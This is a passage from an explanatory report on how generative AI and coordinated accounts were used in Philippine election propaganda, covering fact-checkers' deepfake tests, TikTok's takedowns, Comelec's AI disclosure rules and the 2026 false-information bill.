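Lanuza and colleagues drew on fieldwork from October 2024 to March 2025 and described the use of generative AI in online propaganda as "nascent". They saw it develop from cartoonish greetings by politicians before the campaign to more coordinated attacks on particular camps, and then to larger operations between the main national factions.

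Much of what the researchers found locally depended on people and institutions. In Laoag, the Marcos family's stronghold, video bloggers had formed groups that arranged sponsorships and campaign partnerships. In Cebu City, publicly funded information pages imitated news outlets and could publish faster than the local press. Voters in the city's remote mountain areas relied more on the word of local leaders than on campaigns. AI could help the Cebu pages write faster but couldn't give them their official standing. But the fieldwork ended before the last weeks of the campaign, so it could have missed a late surge in AI use.

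These studies are not fully independent of one another. Lanuza heads research at Sigla, which did the fieldwork for the 2026 paper. Lanuza also worked with Gaw on the 2022 influencer study, so the studies' agreement with Gaw's work partly reflects a shared approach.

In *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, written for the global civil society alliance CIVICUS, Van Damme (2025) concluded that the feared "deepfake election" did not materialise in 2024 and 2025. She also concluded that cheapfakes remained among the most common threats across the Global South. Her case studies are Namibia, Ecuador, Germany and Singapore, not the Philippines, so they show only that the Tsek.ph count fits a wider pattern.

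### Small teams with bigger reach

Michel Andre del Rosario of the Center for Information Resilience and Integrity Studies sees a larger change. He told Allauigan that AI lets small operations run high-impact disinformation that "previously required a team of 50 people". If he is right, AI has both cut the cost of influence operations and opened them to people who could never have afforded one.

The investigation doesn't establish how many people ran the pages, so the figure of 50 is an expert's impression. Gaw's research also suggests a lower baseline, since one troll leader in 2022 worked with four or five creatives, and such a team could make 40 items a month. At that rate, it would have needed about five months to match the roughly 200 tribute posts and toddler items that Allauigan counted. The pages may have published many more.

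Quantity may be the wrong comparison, because AI may have changed what a handful of people can make more than how many people an operation needs. The 2022 team made memes and edited videos, but few such teams had the skills to make a convincing animation of the vice-president as a toddler. Senocip is the best example of the change, since one man produced a talking character in five minutes without actors or a camera.

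AI content still needs an audience, and the AI campaigns of 2025 varied enormously in reach. Comm&Sense's comments came from accounts with almost no followers and got almost no response. Large pages or famous politicians helped spread the Duterte images and the schoolboy video. This fits Gaw's research, which found that campaigns paid far more for an influencer's audience than for footage. Some pages may have built their audiences with AI content, which would support del Rosario's view, but Allauigan's figures don't show how the pages grew.

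The pages also had income that didn't depend on politicians. Allauigan found that Duterte News Info and another page in the network were earning money through Facebook's payments to creators. Kwentong Bubwit, a page that specialised in baby videos, sold pillows of its characters and made advertisements for a nappy brand. Human-made propaganda can pay in the same way. Rappler calculated that YouTubers who exploited Duterte's arrest could earn up to PhP 20,000 a day, as much as the 2022 troll team charged for a month's work. Gaw and colleagues studied operations that worked for political clients. A page funded by advertising can spread propaganda without a client, and cheaper production makes that easier to sustain.

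Later in 2025, a scandal over flood-control spending led to more than a dozen AI videos in which senior politicians appeared to confess to corruption. Thousands of repetitive, throwaway comments on TikTok helped push the videos into users' feeds, according to PCIJ. Whoever promoted them still relied on the older tactic of flooding comment sections.

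## The limits of detection, fact-checking and disclosure rules

Fact-checkers could establish that the shell-art tributes to Duterte and the talking schoolboys were not real. In July 2025, Gaw spoke to VERA Files about posts that contain much less that a fact-checker could check, from TikTok fan accounts devoted to Alice Guo, the former mayor of the small town of Bamban. The interview did not cover AI.

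### Propaganda that looks like entertainment

Guo became nationally known in 2024, when senators investigated her alleged links to illegal offshore gambling companies. By the time of Gaw's interview, Guo was in jail on charges that included human trafficking, and a Manila court had ruled that she was Chinese and had never qualified to be mayor. The fan accounts showed her eating taho (a sweet tofu snack), dancing and attending local festivities.

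Gaw told Hanopol and colleagues that TikTok users would probably see such posts as "native and organic", and that an ordinary person would find it very hard to recognise them as propaganda. She thought the posts could fill gaps in what people knew about Guo, even if they were nobody's main source of information. She called the accounts an "à la carte" influence operation, smaller than those for the Marcoses and Dutertes but using the same methods. She warned that if it worked for Guo, it might work for other controversial figures.

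A clip of Guo eating taho shows only that she ate it, but genuine footage can still mislead. In September 2024, 12 accounts shared similar videos of Alice Guo hugging Shiela Guo as supposed evidence of how close the sisters were. Two of the videos, posted about a minute apart, drew 1.57 million and 2.18 million views. The hug was real, but *Inside Guo-Tok* (Hanopol, Caling and Taruc, 2025) reported that Shiela had told senators two weeks earlier that she was not Alice's biological sister and had accompanied her when she left the country illegally. A fact-checker could add that context but couldn't call the footage fake.

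Some of the accounts made checkable claims, for example that someone had falsified Guo's fingerprint on an official document. But most of the material was flattery. Samuel Cabbuag, a sociologist who worked with Gaw on the 2022 influencer study, said such posts were not necessarily disinformation. In his view, they built a myth of Guo as a complex, humane person fighting for the truth, and people then discussed it instead of the charges.

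Gaw expects larger-than-life portrayals to remain a campaign tactic because politics and entertainment are so closely linked in the Philippines. As a remedy, she tentatively suggested fostering a culture that has "higher expectations for politicians". Such a change would be slow, and nobody is in charge of bringing it about. Higher expectations would apply equally to flattering material made with AI, though Gaw did not make that connection.

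### What TikTok removed

Hanopol and colleagues identified 45 Guo accounts that seemed to coordinate. The accounts used identical captions and hashtags, edited videos in similar styles and reposted one another's content. At least 40 of the usernames appeared on foreign websites, which experts took as a likely sign that someone had used a commercial service to generate accounts.

TikTok replied that it had found no "strong evidence" of coordinated inauthentic behaviour, though it banned two accounts for impersonation. By July, 33 of the 45 accounts were still active, six of them under new names, and VERA Files reported that the owners of the other 12 had deleted them. The two banned accounts are presumably among those 12, but TikTok did not say which accounts it had banned.

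TikTok's decision is defensible. Its policy targets accounts that are both coordinated and inauthentic, and real fans often coordinate. Most of the Guo profiles looked authentic, with selfies and non-political posts, and 19 had links to two groups of Guo's followers on Facebook. TikTok also allows fan accounts that are labeled as fan accounts. Outsiders can see that several accounts posted the same caption, but not whether anyone paid for it. Gaw's team had the same problem with the influencers it flagged in 2022. TikTok can see login and device data that journalists can't, but it gave VERA Files little explanation that others could check.

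TikTok had acted against three other networks in April 2025, shortly before the midterms. One consisted of 124 accounts that posted repetitive content supporting some candidates and opposing others. Another used 36 accounts with invented personas to spread negative stories about a politician. The third had 29 accounts with the Philippine flag in their profiles. According to the South China Morning Post's *TikTok shuts down ‘covert influence networks’ targeting Philippines midterm elections*, the networks had more than 10,000, nearly 19,000 and just over 3,000 followers, respectively.

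The 189 accounts had about 32,000 followers in total. One Guo fan account, @cyliceraxz, had more than 24,600. The comparison is rough because follower counts don't measure views, but it suggests that TikTok's enforcement worked best against fake accounts that few people followed. An operation that recruits real fans, or imitates them well, can build a larger audience and is harder to remove.

TikTok also said it had removed over a million fake or spam accounts and more than 4,000 items that broke its rules on election integrity, misinformation and AI-generated images. It did not say how many of those items involved AI.

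### How fact-checkers test a suspected deepfake

VERA Files sends some suspicious clips to the Deepfakes Analysis Unit (DAU), part of the India-based Misinformation Combat Alliance. The unit's analysts run several detection programs and interpret the results. VERA Files' *FACT CHECK* (2025) describes one such case, a Facebook reel from 22 May, ten days after the vote, in which the late dictator Ferdinand Marcos Sr. complains that his son, the president, has never known hardship and can't understand the poor.

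The analysts first ran the video through the detection tool Hive, which gave high deepfake scores for seconds 8 to 12 and also flagged an earlier moment. They could also see without software that the lips didn't match the sound and the head moved like a puppet's. VERA Files then ran a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture, and found that the talking head was an animated version of a 1985 news photograph, with the same creases in his clothes.

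The voice was harder to judge. Four of the six audio classifiers applied by a tool called Deepfake-o-meter rated it synthetic, but Hive and another tool, Hiya, indicated that it was not AI-generated. The DAU said this might be because the audio was too short to analyse properly or because background noise had interfered. VERA Files could still call the clip fake, because someone had animated an old photograph and there was no record of Marcos making the remark. But the tests didn't show where the voice came from, and an impersonator could have recorded it. When VERA Files published its findings five days after the upload, the reel had 1.5 million views.

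Fact-checkers can also misread a clear result. In October 2025, a scam video used a real 2024 interview with the politician Leni Robredo to make her appear to promote a trading platform. Hive found no tampering with the faces, but three tools rated the voice as AI-generated. A fourth, from the voice-software company ElevenLabs, returned a probability of 11%. In its *FACT CHECK* (2025) on the video, VERA Files originally took this to mean that manipulation was unlikely. Three days later, it issued a correction explaining that the figure was the probability that the voice came from ElevenLabs' own program. An entirely synthetic voice from a competitor's program could therefore get a low score.

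The "polvoron" video of July 2024 seemed to show President Marcos taking cocaine. On 23 July, about a day after it came out, the police and the National Bureau of Investigation announced that parts of the man's outer ear differed from the president's. GetReal Labs, a forensics company, also examined the video and saw differences in the ears, the structure of the face and the hairline. It explained that a face swap covers the area from the eyebrows to the chin and from ear to ear, so the original person's ears remain visible. Such differences can be evidence that the man is not Marcos, but they don't show that anyone used AI, since a lookalike's ears would also differ from the president's.

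The DAU's software gave mostly inconclusive results on the blurry July copy of the video. After one of the video's publishers uploaded a clearer copy on 25 August, the unit found signs of a face swap. Even then, one tool gave only 67% confidence that someone had manipulated the face with AI, and 45% for unusual facial features. VERA Files acknowledged that it could not give a definitive rating when the video appeared. If a fake were released in the last week of a campaign, a clearer copy that took a month to appear would come too late to help check it before the vote.

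### Comelec's rules for AI

Before the midterms, the chairman of Comelec, the Philippine Commission on Elections, proposed banning AI from the campaign. Galaura (2024), in *COMELEC urged to regulate AI and deepfakes, not content*, reported on lawyers who favoured other approaches. Ona Caritos of the Legal Network for Truthful Elections wanted disclosure, because her group had studied other countries and found that regulating content led to censorship and abuse. Oliver Xavier Reyes, a law lecturer at the University of the Philippines, preferred regulating the platforms, since that would not restrict the campaigns' own speech.

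Comelec chose to require disclosure and prohibit certain practices in Resolution 11064 of September 2024. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Social Media, Artificial Intelligence, and Internet Technology* (2024) require candidates and parties to disclose any AI in their campaign material, explain how they used it to manipulate the content and confirm that everyone depicted consented. Videos must include the notice in writing and in speech, at both the beginning and the end. The material also needs a watermark or similar technology that records when it was created and how it was edited.

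The prohibitions apply to any individual and cover deepfakes, cheapfakes and "false amplifiers", meaning fake accounts, bots and groups of fake supporters. But these count as possible election offences only when someone uses them to spread disinformation or misinformation about a candidate, a party or the election itself. Fake supporters who shared only true information could arguably stay within the rules.

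A Comelec task force enforces the rules. It gathers evidence, orders suspects to explain themselves, files complaints and asks platforms to take content down. If a platform refuses, the task force can refer the matter to other agencies.

The original resolution also required anyone who ran an account mainly to promote or oppose a candidate to register it. In November 2024, Comelec exempted private individuals and entities, according to The Manila Times' *Comelec amends guidelines on use of social media* (2024). The exemption spared ordinary supporters the paperwork, but it also covered covert influencers. Although few of them would have registered voluntarily, the old rule would have let Comelec request the removal of an unregistered campaign account without proving that anyone had paid for it or that its posts were false.

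Even people who were open about using AI didn't always meet the disclosure standard. FactRakers, a fact-checking project by journalism students at the University of the Philippines, examined a campaign video for Ang Probinsyano, a group seeking party-list seats in the House. The Facebook page Pinoy Time Traveler uploaded it on 27 March 2025. The page's administrator readily confirmed that the people in it were AI-generated, and the post carried Facebook's AI label, but the video didn't meet Comelec's requirement for written and spoken notices. Two other AI videos by the page, which the party reposted, had written notices but no spoken ones.

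Rules are rarely easier to enforce than in this case, because the maker answered questions and a party openly shared the work. They would be much harder to enforce against anonymous pages.

### Labels that disappear

Ay Grabe, the Facebook page behind the AI schoolboys, tagged its content as AI-generated and "for entertainment purposes only". PCIJ found that other users spliced its videos and spread them as real. The page later posted a disclaimer on Facebook, but by then the material had reached other platforms. Comelec's rules did not cover the videos, because they appeared after the official election period ended on 11 June and were about an impeachment rather than a candidate.

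A hashtag is part of a post, not the video file, so anyone who downloads a clip and uploads it again can omit the label, deliberately or not. This happened during the campaign to the video of the first lady dancing in Rome. FactRakers traced it to a YouTube post of 28 April tagged "#ai" and "#funny". Others later used it to promote Duterte's candidates. In 2026, VERA Files checked a clip of President Marcos telling the ombudsman to prioritise a case against a senator, and found that the original had carried the words "AI Parody".

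Comelec required campaign material to contain disclosure notices that would be hard to remove. These are better than a hashtag, but in videos they go at the start and end, which anyone with a basic editing app can trim.

### The 2026 false-information bill

Some lawmakers want criminal penalties that would apply outside elections too. On 3 June 2026, the House of Representatives approved House Bill 9465, the Digital Media Anti-False Information Act, by 286 votes to three, with seven abstentions. People who knowingly spread false information with intent to cause verifiable public harm or threaten national security could face six to 12 years in prison and fines of PhP 500,000 to 2 million, according to Newsbytes.PH's *House passes bill targeting troll farms, fake accounts* (2026). The bill targets troll farms, bot networks, fake-account syndicates and AI-generated media released without disclosure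 in order to mislead.

The bill would punish those who finance or direct false information as well as those who post it, according to Cepeda (2026) in *Fake news bill in Philippines*. That is the best argument for the bill, and it could help against the trade Gaw describes, though prosecutors would still have to trace the client through intermediaries.

The bill's lead author is House Majority Leader Sandro Marcos, the president's eldest son. He called concerns about censorship "actually very valid" but said censorship was not the aim. The bill exempts journalism, satire, academic discussion and criticism of the government.

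Opponents don't trust the state to apply those exemptions fairly. By August, 67 newsrooms and more than 80 journalists had signed a statement against the bill. Justin Daduya of the Sigla Research Center compared the bill to the Anti-Terrorism Act of 2020, which also set a demanding standard for intent. He said the authorities have since used that law to prosecute government critics.

Josalee Deinla, secretary-general of the National Union of Peoples' Lawyers, made a more detailed case in an interview for CIVICUS Lens' *PHILIPPINES* (2026). She argued that most of the safeguards work only as defences once an investigation has begun, so a critic could go through arrest, detention and legal costs before being acquitted. She also reads the bill as covering "reckless disregard for the truth", which could make it a crime to carelessly share a convincing deepfake, while Cepeda reports that a conviction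 requires actual knowledge that the information is false.

Deinla accepts that disinformation is a real problem and supports regulating the systems that amplify it and make it profitable. She objects that the bill regulates these systems weakly. Platforms would face administrative penalties and written warnings, while individuals could go to prison. Government agencies would have to correct their own misleading statements but would face no penalty if they didn't.

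The bill would also do little about the posts Gaw described in her interview. Hanopol and colleagues recall that in 2022, TikTok fan accounts turned Sandro Marcos himself into a teenage heartthrob. A law against false information would not obviously apply to a flattering video of a real politician, regardless of who paid for it.

The House approved the bill on second reading on 26 May, the same day it received the committee report, according to Bulatlat's *Swift dev’t of anti-disinformation bill alarms groups* (2026). Chua explained in *More moves to regulate online disinformation* (2026) that the wider package of proposals in Congress includes powers to order the removal of content, and that some of the bills would impose maximum penalties on journalists found liable for disinformation.

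The Senate has been slower. In August its committee on public information had no chairman and had not begun discussing the proposals. House Bill 9465 was still awaiting Senate approval in early September 2026, and the Senate is not known to have acted on it since.
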